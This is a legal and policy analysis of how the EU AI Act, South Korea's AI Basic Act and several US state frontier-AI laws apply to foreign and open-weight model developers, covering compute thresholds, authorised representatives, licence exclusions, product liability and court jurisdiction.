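For example, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. With active parameters, the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. With total parameters, it gives about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The second figure is wrong for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, but an official who applied the Commission's formula literally could arrive at it.

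The formula also gives the amount of training data that would put a 2026 model over the threshold, using only its number of active parameters. A model with 37 billion active parameters reaches the threshold at about 45 trillion tokens, one with 50 billion at about 33 trillion, and one with 100 billion at about 17 trillion.

The Commission also allows compute to be estimated from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Assuming a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, as the Commission does in an example with similar chips, gives about 5 × 10^24 operations. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is about twice as high, and the Commission counts all operations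 equally, whatever their precision. With the higher peak and the same utilisation, the estimate is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Real utilisation was probably much lower, but an outsider has to guess it.

Both estimates may leave out some of the compute that counts. To decide whether a model is in the systemic-risk class, the Commission counts all the compute that contributed to its capabilities, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates a hundred samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all hundred.

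Generating synthetic data can add a lot of compute. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes roughly six. If a model of the same size generated ten tokens for each one kept, each synthetic token kept would take 20 operations per active parameter to produce and six to train on. If 10 trillion of DeepSeek-V3's training tokens had been produced this way (there is no indication that they were), generating them would have added about 7.4 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total just over the threshold.

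An outside regulator therefore cannot settle a close case from a model card. It may not know how many tokens the developer generated and discarded, how long training continued after the main run, or whether the developer started from another model's weights, whose compute also counts. It must also exclude failed experiments and safety tests, which a total based on a cloud provider's bill might include. The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, within 30 per cent of the true figure, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 when the true value is slightly above 10^25.

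The technical documentation must cover the computing resources used in training, which would help show whether a model is in the systemic-risk class. But a qualifying open-source developer doesn't have to write that documentation unless its model is in that class. The exemption therefore removes the document that would show whether the developer is entitled to it. The Commission can still request the figures, but a developer with no staff or assets in the EU can ignore the request.

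### Appointing a representative

*Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* applies to providers established outside the EU, and its text has not changed since the legislators adopted it.

1. Before placing the model on the market, the provider appoints a representative established in the EU and gives it a written mandate. The provider must enable the representative to do its job.
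2. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has fulfilled its duties under Article 53 and, where it applies, Article 55.
3. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model is placed on the market, along with the provider's contact details.
4. If the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the representative supplies the information needed to demonstrate compliance. It also cooperates with the authorities in any action concerning the model, even when another company has built the model into its own system.
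5. The authorities may contact the representative "in addition to or instead of" the provider.
6. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why.

The second step is difficult for an outside firm. Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing in 2025, points out that checking the provider's compliance may require access to a wide range of internal documents. For a systemic-risk model, these could include adversarial testing results. Few laboratories will want to share such material with a small representative office, but a representative that receives only a signed assurance can't verify much.

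The duty to resign gives the representative a reason to ask questions early, and the representative's message to the AI Office may be the first sign of a problem. But the resignation also leaves the authorities without a local contact when they need one. Article 54 doesn't specify how quickly the provider must appoint a successor, or whether it must suspend the model in the meantime. A provider that continues without a representative is presumably in breach, but it was probably in breach already, since the representative had a reason to resign.

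Article 54 also doesn't create a public register of representatives. The representative must give the AI Office a copy of the mandate on request, but Article 54 doesn't require the provider to announce the appointment. An EU company that wants to know who represents a foreign provider may have to ask the provider. Friedl notes that importers of high-risk AI systems must check that the provider has appointed a representative. Article 54 doesn't require the same check from those who bring a model's weights into Europe.

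A foreign provider of a closed model almost certainly needs a representative. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), takes those requests as a sign that the Office expects providers to have appointed one already. His firm sells representative services, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but Article 54 supports him where no exemption applies.

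### What the representative is liable for

Authorities could enforce the rules much more effectively through a local representative if they could fine it for the foreign provider's breaches, but Article 54 doesn't expressly allow this. The best argument for liability starts with Article 2(1)(f), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which brings authorised representatives within the scope of the Act. Article 54 also imposes several duties directly on them, including the duty to resign. A representative that knowingly stays on when it should resign, or destroys the documentation, has therefore broken its own obligations.

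Friedl argues that representatives can be fined under Article 99(4)(b). This seems doubtful for representatives of general-purpose model providers, because Article 99(4)(b) refers to representatives under Article 22, who act for providers of high-risk AI systems. The fines specific to general-purpose models are in Article 101, which refers to the provider. It is therefore uncertain which penalty, if any, applies when a model provider's representative neglects its own duties.

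The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has raised a similar question. Article 27 requires many companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there, or monitor their behaviour, to appoint a representative. A recital adds that the representative should be subject to enforcement proceedings if the company doesn't comply. In *Rondón v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK* (2021), a claimant tried to rely on this in the High Court in London. He objected to a profile of him in a database run by an American company, World Compliance, and sued the company's representative instead of the company.

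The court struck out the claim. It held that the representative has a real role in dealing with regulators and individuals, but does not take on the foreign company's liability. It reasoned that legislators who wanted such an unusual result would have stated it clearly in the articles, not left it to a recital. The judgment does not bind courts in the EU, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had already taken much the same view in its guidelines, which limit the representative's direct liability to the representative's own duties.

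The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries such as social networks and hosting services, has a liability provision that Article 54 of the AI Act lacks. Its Article 13 requires an intermediary that offers services in the EU without an establishment there to appoint a legal representative, which can be held liable for breaches of the Act. The intermediary must also give the representative the necessary powers and sufficient resources, and publish the representative's contact details. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, two years before the AI Act, so legislators had a model for stronger liability and did not copy it.

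A court would therefore probably treat an AI Act representative more like the one in *Rondón* than the one in the Digital Services Act. The words "instead of" in Article 54(4) support the opposite view, because they let the authorities deal with the representative alone. But the same sentence uses the word "addressed" for the representative's role in compliance issues, which more naturally describes receiving correspondence than paying the provider's fine.

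Stronger liability would make representatives more useful to a regulator than they are under the existing rule, but harder to find. Few firms would agree to answer for a frontier model made by a company they can't control without a high fee or a large deposit. A big American laboratory could pay, but a small foreign developer might find nobody willing to represent it.

### South Korea's domestic agent

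South Korea also requires some foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic agent, but the duty depends on the size of the business rather than the model's licence. Its AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign AI business must appoint an agent if it has no address or place of business in the country and meets a threshold for revenue or users. The agent's tasks include submitting the results of safety measures to the government. If the agent breaks the law in carrying out its tasks, the Act attributes the breach to the foreign company. The agent is not liable for the company's own breaches.

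Press reports from January 2026 gave three alternative thresholds under the implementing decree: total annual revenue of about 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI service sales of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users in Korea. The reports differed on whether the sales threshold covered all AI sales or only those in Korea.

A start-up that only publishes weights would rarely meet any of these thresholds. It has no paying customers in Korea, and even on the wider reading it would need substantial AI sales elsewhere to reach the second threshold. It might have a million Korean users in the ordinary sense, but neither the company nor the government can easily count people who run the model on their own computers. If a firm in Seoul builds a popular app on the weights, the people who use the app are more naturally considered the firm's users than the developer's.

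A large foreign conglomerate that earns billions from online shopping at home, however, could meet the first threshold without selling anything in Korea, if that threshold counts worldwide revenue from any business. The government would still have to show that publishing free weights makes the company an AI business operator whose conduct affects the Korean market. So a developer that only releases weights could in principle need a Korean agent, but the rule is much more likely to apply to a rich company that develops AI as a side project than to a small laboratory with a very popular model.

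The EU and Korean rules produce almost opposite results in some cases. A Canadian start-up that sells access to a closed general-purpose model to a single customer in Spain needs an EU representative, but it would not need a Korean agent if that customer were in Korea. A Chinese company whose chatbot has a million daily users in Korea needs an agent there, but it may not need an EU representative if the model behind the chatbot is open and below the systemic-risk threshold.

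### Duties without a local contact

The Toronto company's MIT-licensed model is below the systemic-risk threshold. If the upload placed the model on the EU market, the company must have a copyright policy, publish a training summary and cooperate with the AI Office. If it also published enough information about the model's architecture and use, it doesn't have to appoint a representative in the EU, so the Office will have to write to it in Toronto.

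If the company changes the licence to forbid commercial use, it needs a representative, although the model is no more dangerous and probably has fewer users. If it trains a successor with 2 × 10^25 operations, it needs one under any licence. The Act is therefore strictest for the models likely to be most capable, which is reasonable enough. But a strong, openly licensed model with millions of European users can still qualify for the lighter duties if the developer keeps the training compute below 10^25 operations and the Commission does not designate it.

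The representative requirement also depends on the developer's cooperation. It makes laboratories that accept EU law easy to contact, but a laboratory that rejects EU law will not appoint a representative, and Article 54 gives the AI Office no power to appoint one on its behalf.

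## How foreign developers have responded: compliance, territorial exclusion and silence

Most large American AI companies have agreed to a common way of showing that they comply with the AI Act. The best-known Chinese laboratories have not, and have said almost nothing publicly about the Act. A few developers, including Tencent and Meta, instead wrote licences that do not permit use of their models in the EU. In summer 2026, both companies released newer models without this restriction.

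### Who signed the code of practice

The clearest public record of how developers have responded is the list of companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the transparency and copyright chapters give every provider a way to show that it meets its Article 53 duties. The safety and security chapter does the same for the Article 55 duties on systemic-risk models. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them, and the Commission assesses whether those means are adequate.

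Signing the EU code of practice had some advantages. The AI Office promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

As of September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the Commission's list. Nine of them are North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer. xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that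 the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu AI are not on the list.

The code is voluntary, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a company is breaking the law. The training summary is a better test, because Article 53 requires providers to publish one even for open-source models. There is no public sign that any of these six Chinese laboratories has published a summary on the AI Office's template or appointed a representative under the Act. The lack of evidence about representatives means little, because the EU has no public register of them and a developer of open models below the systemic-risk threshold doesn't have to appoint a representative.

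A summary may also not be due yet. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so it has until August 2027 to comply for that model. It could claim the same deadline for V3.1, released in August 2025, because it made V3.1 by training V3 further, and the Commission treats further training by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle. The argument does not apply to any model that DeepSeek has trained from scratch since then.

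Tencent's silence about its newest models is harder to explain. In July 2026 it released the language model Hy3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. Tencent announced that developers worldwide could download and use the model, so it is hard to argue that it never offered Hy3 to Europeans. The *Hy3* model page gives detailed instructions for running and fine-tuning the model and an email address for the team, but it doesn't include a training summary or list an EU representative. Tencent may have published a summary elsewhere, though the model page is the obvious place for it.

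Hy3 probably doesn't need a representative. It has 21 billion active parameters, so by the six-operations rule it would cross the systemic-risk threshold only after about 79 trillion training tokens. The successor described in Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* might need one. It has 49 billion active parameters and would cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. Tencent's page gives no token count, but Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. If Hy4 preview is over the threshold, the Apache licence would not exempt Tencent from appointing a representative.

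### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU without a treaty. In the form relevant here, a company adopts EU rules for all its customers because this is cheaper than offering a separate European version of its product. Apple, for example, moved new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU rule requiring a common charging port. Bradford also uses the term for cases where other governments copy EU law.

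She gives five conditions for the effect. The EU market must be large, and the EU must have the capacity to regulate and the will to set strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. The company's product or production must also be hard to divide between markets. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this theory to the draft AI Act in 2022, before legislators had settled the duties on general-purpose models. They tentatively expected companies to follow parts of the Act worldwide, especially large American technology companies with AI systems that the draft classed as high-risk.

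A company stays in the EU if its earnings there exceed the cost of compliance. If it stays, it applies the EU rules everywhere when a separate European version would cost more than doing so. Suppose a company earns €40 million a year from European API customers and can comply for €5 million. A separate European model would cost another €6 million, while using the compliant model everywhere would cost €1 million in lost performance. The company would therefore comply and use the compliant model everywhere, including for customers in Brazil.

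With no European revenue, the same laboratory has no income to weigh against the €5 million, so it stops at the first step. It might still comply if it expected to pay fines otherwise, but a developer that only releases weights has little in the EU that an authority could seize. Its main gain from Europe is users, who may build tools for the model, improve its reputation or become customers later. A laboratory can get most of these benefits without complying.

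Published weights are very hard to divide between markets. If a French newspaper reserves its articles against text mining, a developer that wanted to respect the reservation only in France would have to train two models. So when an open-weight developer complies, users everywhere get the resulting model. Google, which signed the whole code and sells many services in Europe, also publishes the open-weight Gemma models, so any care it takes over their training data also benefits users outside Europe.

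The list of signatories fits this theory fairly well, since the nine North American companies all have European customers to keep. But Meta earns billions from advertising in Europe and still refused to sign. Revenue gives a company a reason to comply with the Act, but the company can comply without accepting the Commission's preferred method.

### What the exclusion clauses forbid

A developer that doesn't want to comply can use its licence to try to stay off the EU market. Tencent and Meta used quite different clauses for this.

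Tencent's licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator it released in September 2025, grants rights only within a "Territory", defined as the whole world except the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea (Tencent, 2025). Licensees may distribute the model, and other models trained to imitate it, only inside the Territory. They also may not use or display the model's output outside it, so an advertising agency in New York breaks the licence if it puts a generated image on a billboard in Milan.

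Tencent may not be able to enforce much of this. Under its opening line, the agreement doesn't apply in the excluded places, so an engineer who downloads the weights in Lyon could deny having any contract with Tencent. Tencent would then have to rely on intellectual property rights in the weights, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects numbers produced by an automated training process. Tencent also disclaims any rights in the model's output, so it could object to the billboard in Milan only as a breach of contract, and the licence sends such disputes to the Hong Kong courts. Tencent probably wants the clause mainly as evidence that it never supplied the model in Europe.

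Meta's restriction on Llama 4 depends on where the user is based, not where the model runs. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. End users of products that contain these models are exempt. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta interprets the restriction narrowly, allowing a company based outside the EU to sell products containing the models to European customers and to have staff in a European office develop those products.

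| | Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 licence | Meta's Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Can a firm in Lyon build a product on the model? | No | No |
| Can a firm in Boston sell its product in Spain? | No | Yes |
| Can the Boston firm's staff in Paris work on it? | No | Yes |
| Can a customer in Madrid use it? | No | Yes |
| Can a firm in Lyon use the model under the licence if it stays text-only? | Not applicable | No, because the model itself is multimodal |

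The Llama clause doesn't affect Meta's text-only models. Hugging Face user ptrdvn asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether the clause covered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, whose policy contains the same words. Meta replied that this model handles only text. All Llama 4 models, by contrast, are multimodal.

The two companies also differed in whether they tried to stop downloads. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the Hugging Face pages for its multimodal versions carried a notice, quoted in Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, that Meta had disallowed downloads from the EU. Such a block doesn't prevent a permitted user elsewhere from posting another copy. Tencent seems to have relied on the wording of its licence for at least some models. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* page lists the weights of a July 2025 Tencent language model as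 available on Hugging Face under the company's community licence.

Neither Meta nor Tencent seems to have acted because of the AI Act alone. In 2024 Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", but ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that Meta still planned to release the models in the UK, which has similar data protection law. Tencent excluded the UK, although the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Data protection and copyright rules are at least as plausible a motive as the AI Act.

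### Why the newer models have no exclusion

Tencent dropped its territorial exclusion between two versions of the same model. It released *Hy3 preview* under its own community licence in April 2026 and the final version under Apache 2.0 in July. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that the change removed geographical restrictions that had held back adoption. On the *Hy3* discussion page, a user in the EU thanked the company for listening to feedback and removing the "EU license blocks".

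Besides allowing downloads, Tencent now offers Hy3 in South Korea, which its earlier licence excluded, through the South Korean company Cafe24. If South Korea's revenue threshold counts worldwide revenue, Tencent probably needs a Korean agent, regardless of its Hy3 sales there.

Meta made a similar change. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). A month earlier it had removed from its paid API's terms a ban on using multimodal models in the EU, according to *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The older clauses remain in force for the models they came with. Meta's help page still applies the EU restriction to the multimodal models in Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, and Tencent's change to Hy3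 doesn't relicense HunyuanImage.

An unrestricted licence can also leave a developer with fewer duties than a licence that bars Europeans but fails to keep the developer outside the rules, because a developer that bars Europeans cannot rely on the open-source exemptions. Neither company has given this as its reason, and wanting more users is enough to explain the choice. Still, a developer's lawyers would have little reason to object to an unrestricted licence.

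### Who becomes the provider of an excluded model

If a developer excludes its model from the EU, the Commission treats whoever builds the model into a product sold there, rather than the developer, as the model's provider. The exclusion must be unequivocal and must cover building the model into systems meant for the EU.

The wording of Tencent's HunyuanImage clause seems to meet this test. Meta's Llama clause almost certainly does not, because Meta expressly lets foreign companies sell Llama products in Europe. So if a Boston firm builds Llama 4 into a product and sells it in Spain, Meta remains the provider of the model. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, so it would have until August 2027 to comply.

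Suppose instead that the Toronto company from the earlier example adopts a clause like Tencent's for its 30-billion-parameter model. The Boston firm ignores the clause, builds the model into a customer-service assistant and sells it to a Spanish bank. This breaks the licence and makes the firm the model's provider under EU law. Because the licence bars use in the EU, the open-source exemptions don't apply, so the firm has all the Article 53 duties and must appoint a representative before the sale.

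The firm can do some of this because it has the weights, which let it describe the architecture and test the model's performance. It can also reasonably guess whether the model poses systemic risk, since a dense model of this size would cross the threshold only after training on about 56 trillion tokens, more than most developers have reported using. It would be much less confident about a model with 100 billion parameters.

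The training data is a much bigger problem. The AI Office's template for the summary calls for, among other things, a list of the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of text scraped, which the Boston firm cannot learn from the weights. The firm also cannot find out whether the Toronto company respected rightsholders' reservations, and it cannot go back and respect them itself. The technical documentation must also cover the training process, the computing resources and the energy used, and that information is in the Toronto company's records.

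The AI Act obliges providers to give companies that build on their models information about training data, including where it came from and how the provider selected it. But the Toronto company is no longer a provider in the EU, so it owes the Boston firm nothing under the Act. The exclusion therefore leaves the Boston firm with the provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. A firm that only modifies a model has to document just its own modification, but the guidelines offer no comparable relief for the Boston firm.

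The Boston firm could ask the Toronto company for a European licence and the missing records, or switch to another model. Both are sensible choices, and encouraging them may be the rule's most useful effect. The rule does not affect Europeans who download the excluded weights and run them privately, because they place no product on the market. If the exclusion holds, the model they use has no provider.

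### Who pays when a free component causes harm

The AI Act's duties mostly concern documentation and safety work, and breaking them leads to fines. People injured by a product must seek compensation under other law, chiefly the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The Directive expressly includes software, and it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those of an applicant who missed out on a job because of a bad ranking.

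Suppose a firm in Lyon sells an app that controls home heating using a free foreign model built into it. If the model sets a boiler wrongly and causes a fire, the homeowner can claim from the Lyon firm, because the manufacturer of a finished product is liable for defective components in it. She doesn't need to find out who trained the model or sue them abroad.

The model's developer may also be liable, depending on how it released the weights. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to one of its recitals, a manufacturer that later builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software, but the software's developer is not. A university group that publishes a model under Apache 2.0 is therefore probably not liable.

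It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that publishes free weights as part of its business. The recitals treat software as commercial when the supplier charges for it, or takes personal data in return and uses that data for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. They don't directly address a company that gives its weights away to win customers for something else. If the exemption doesn't apply, the developer may be liable alongside the Lyon firm as the manufacturer of a defective component, which can be intangible. A developer that had excluded the EU would argue that it never placed the component on the market, which is a defence under the Directive.

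If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The Directive defines this representative as someone in the EU with a written mandate to perform specified tasks for the manufacturer. A representative appointed under Article 54 of the AI Act seems to fit that definition, so it could perhaps be liable for damage caused by its client's model, even if it is not liable for the client's fines. No court has decided this, and a representative would object that its mandate concerns paperwork for the AI Office, not the safety of a heating app. Firms that offer this service still have good reason to check whether their insurance covers such claims.

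The Lyon firm's difficulty is again a lack of information. A court can order it to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the case is too technically complex for the homeowner to prove. The firm may struggle to rebut this presumption if it knows little about how the developer trained the model. It cannot use a disclaimer in the model's licence against the homeowner, and the licence may expose it to further liability. The HunyuanImage licence, for example, requires a user to compensate Tencent for third-party claims over that user's use of the model.

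## How US state frontier laws reach developers outside the state

California, New York and Illinois start with how much computation a developer used to train its model and how much revenue it earns when deciding whether their frontier AI laws apply, whereas the EU's AI Act applies to a foreign developer once it has placed a model on the EU market. None of the three state laws requires the developer to have an office in the state, so as written they cover a laboratory in Hangzhou almost as readily as one in San Francisco. A state would find it harder to sue the Hangzhou laboratory, because the US Constitution limits which foreign companies a state can bring before its courts.

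### Thresholds for compute and revenue

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The operations count includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer does later. A *large* frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

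When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, it covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute and made their models available to New York residents, and it extended to some distilled models (Mondaq, *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). In March 2026 she signed an amendment that adopted California's thresholds (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version also leaves out distilled models (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). A foreign laboratory that distils a strong open-weight model is therefore outside the Act unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

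In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with the same two thresholds.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Territorial wording | None | Covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Only in the registration duty |
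| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration by large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Fine for not registering | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
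| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General; a state office for registration | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for registration |

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example if a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. In Illinois, the framework and audit requirements do not take effect until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

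The fines apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has legal duties, but none of the three statutes sets a fine for ignoring them. An attorney general might use more general laws instead. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, and New York law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated illegality in business. It is unsettled whether either law can be used to enforce the start-up's duties.

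### Where a published model is deployed

Under all three statutes, a developer deploys a frontier model when it gives outsiders access for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This includes publishing weights. The word "copying" fits downloads better than API access, because API customers never receive a copy of the model. The definition excludes releases made mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois also excludes those made mainly for research. A developer that lets anyone use its weights commercially would struggle to claim either exclusion.

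The statutes are much less clear about where deployment happens. SB 53 has no territorial wording, so read literally, it covers a Japanese company that trains a model in Osaka and offers it only in Japan. A court would probably avoid that result, because California courts presume that a state statute does not apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature shows that it should. SB 53 does require courts to interpret it liberally, but this is weak evidence that the legislature meant to regulate conduct in Japan. The court would still have to decide what must happen in California for the law to apply, and the statute contains very little guidance on that.

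New York did include a scope clause. The text introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) limits the Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. "Operating" is broad enough to cover a Canadian company's model that an engineer in Brooklyn runs on her own hardware, even though the company has done nothing in New York. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) likewise advises companies that the location of their headquarters does not by itself decide whether the Act covers them.

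New York's registration rule is narrower. The codified section, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a large developer to register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, so the duty depends on what the developer itself does in New York. A foreign company could owe New York a transparency report because other people run its model there, and still argue that it need not register. The state would reply that a developer deploys a model partly in New York when it makes the weights available to somebody there. Illinois uses similar wording for its registration duty and has no scope clause for the rest of its law.

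Unlike the EU, New York also doesn't require a local contact. To register, a developer must list its offices in the state and name three people who can answer official inquiries, but those people can all be in Hangzhou. The Act doesn't treat registration as consent to be sued in New York either.

If a foreign developer ignores these laws, its duties do not pass to an American company, unlike under the EU guidelines, where the Boston firm in the earlier example takes them over. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used the 10^26 operations, so a company that downloads and fine-tunes a foreign model does not qualify. New York's daily fine is for failing to make a required filing, and only large frontier developers have to file, so the fine does not cover a cloud company that only runs a foreign model. A regulator might still try to apply it to one, because the provision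 refers to "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines.

### Alibaba, a start-up and a weights-only developer

Alibaba reported revenue of about 996 billion yuan ($137 billion) for the year to March 2025, more than 270 times the revenue threshold. The statutes count the whole group's gross revenue and don't limit it to AI or to the United States, so Alibaba's revenue from online shopping in China counts.

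Outsiders can't easily tell whether Alibaba meets the compute test. It trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, a model trained on that much data would need about 460 billion active parameters to exceed 10^26 operations. Tencent's Hy4 preview, for comparison, has 49 billion. A more recent Alibaba model may have exceeded the threshold, especially since reinforcement learning counts. If one has, Alibaba must publish a framework under SB 53. It would also struggle to claim that it does nothing in the United States, because its cloud division runs data centres in California and Virginia.

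Foreign start-ups are more likely to fall below the revenue threshold. Zhipu AI reported revenue of about 312 million yuan (roughly $43 million) for 2024. For 2027, the three states will use its 2026 revenue, which would have to be more than eleven times the 2024 figure for Zhipu to count as a large developer. If Zhipu trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but didn't grow that much, the states would require a transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework or registration, and Zhipu would not face fines.

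The revenue of a start-up's affiliates can change this result. The statutes treat companies under common control as affiliates. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue counts towards DeepSeek's total. Neither company publishes full accounts, so an attorney general would have to estimate the total or obtain it from them.

The Toronto company from the earlier examples trained its open model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, so none of the three laws applies. Suppose the company publishes a successor trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $80 million a year, all of it in Canada. It would then be a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report. The report needs little more than the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages and types of output, and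 the intended uses and any restrictions. A good model card already contains most of this, and the statutes accept a model card.

If a Canadian supermarket chain with billions in revenue buys the company, the company becomes a large developer, even though its model and users haven't changed and it still has no business in California. It must then write a framework, and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't. The state would then need to find a court that can hear the case.

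### When a court can hear the case

The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process limits the power of state courts over outsiders. A court can hear any kind of claim against a company that is "at home" in the state, usually because it is incorporated or has its headquarters there. It can hear a claim against another company only if the company purposefully directed some activity at the state, the claim arises from or relates to that activity, and it is reasonable for the court to hear the case.

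*J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) shows how strict the requirement of purposeful contact can be. A metal-shearing machine made by an English company injured Robert Nicastro in New Jersey. The company sold its machines throughout the United States through an independent distributor in Ohio, and its officials attended American trade shows, though none in New Jersey. At most four of its machines ended up in the state. The Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts could not hear the case. Four justices reasoned that the company had targeted the United States as a whole but not New Jersey. Two others agreed with the result on narrower grounds, partly to avoid deciding how the rules apply to companies that sell worldwide online.

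In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), a police officer in Georgia seized about $97,000 in cash from two gamblers, who sued him in Nevada, where they felt the loss. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Nevada court lacked jurisdiction over him because he had done nothing in Nevada and the gamblers' own links with the state were not enough.

*Ford Motor Co. v. Montana* (2021) is more helpful to a state. Two people had accidents in Ford cars in Montana and Minnesota, but Ford had originally sold the cars in other states. Ford argued that its business in Montana and Minnesota had not caused the claims. The Court held that Ford could still be sued there because it had extensively advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states. A developer that sells API access to Californians is in a similar position. If it also publishes weights, a suit over its missing safety framework would relate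 to its California business, even if the downloads alone would not be enough for jurisdiction.

The most relevant decision on online conduct is *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). Brandon Briskin bought fitness clothes on his phone in California. He alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, had installed tracking software on the phone and used his data to build a profile of him. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that courts in California could hear his claims. It reasoned that a company can aim its conduct at California even if it treats Californians the same as everyone else, as Shopify argued it did, and that Shopify allegedly knew his phone was in California.

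*Briskin* binds only federal courts in the West. An attorney general's suit under a state AI law would usually stay in state court, because a state does not count as a "citizen" under the rule that lets foreign defendants move many cases to federal court. California state judges could find *Briskin* persuasive but would not have to follow it, and judges in New York and Illinois have even less reason to follow it.

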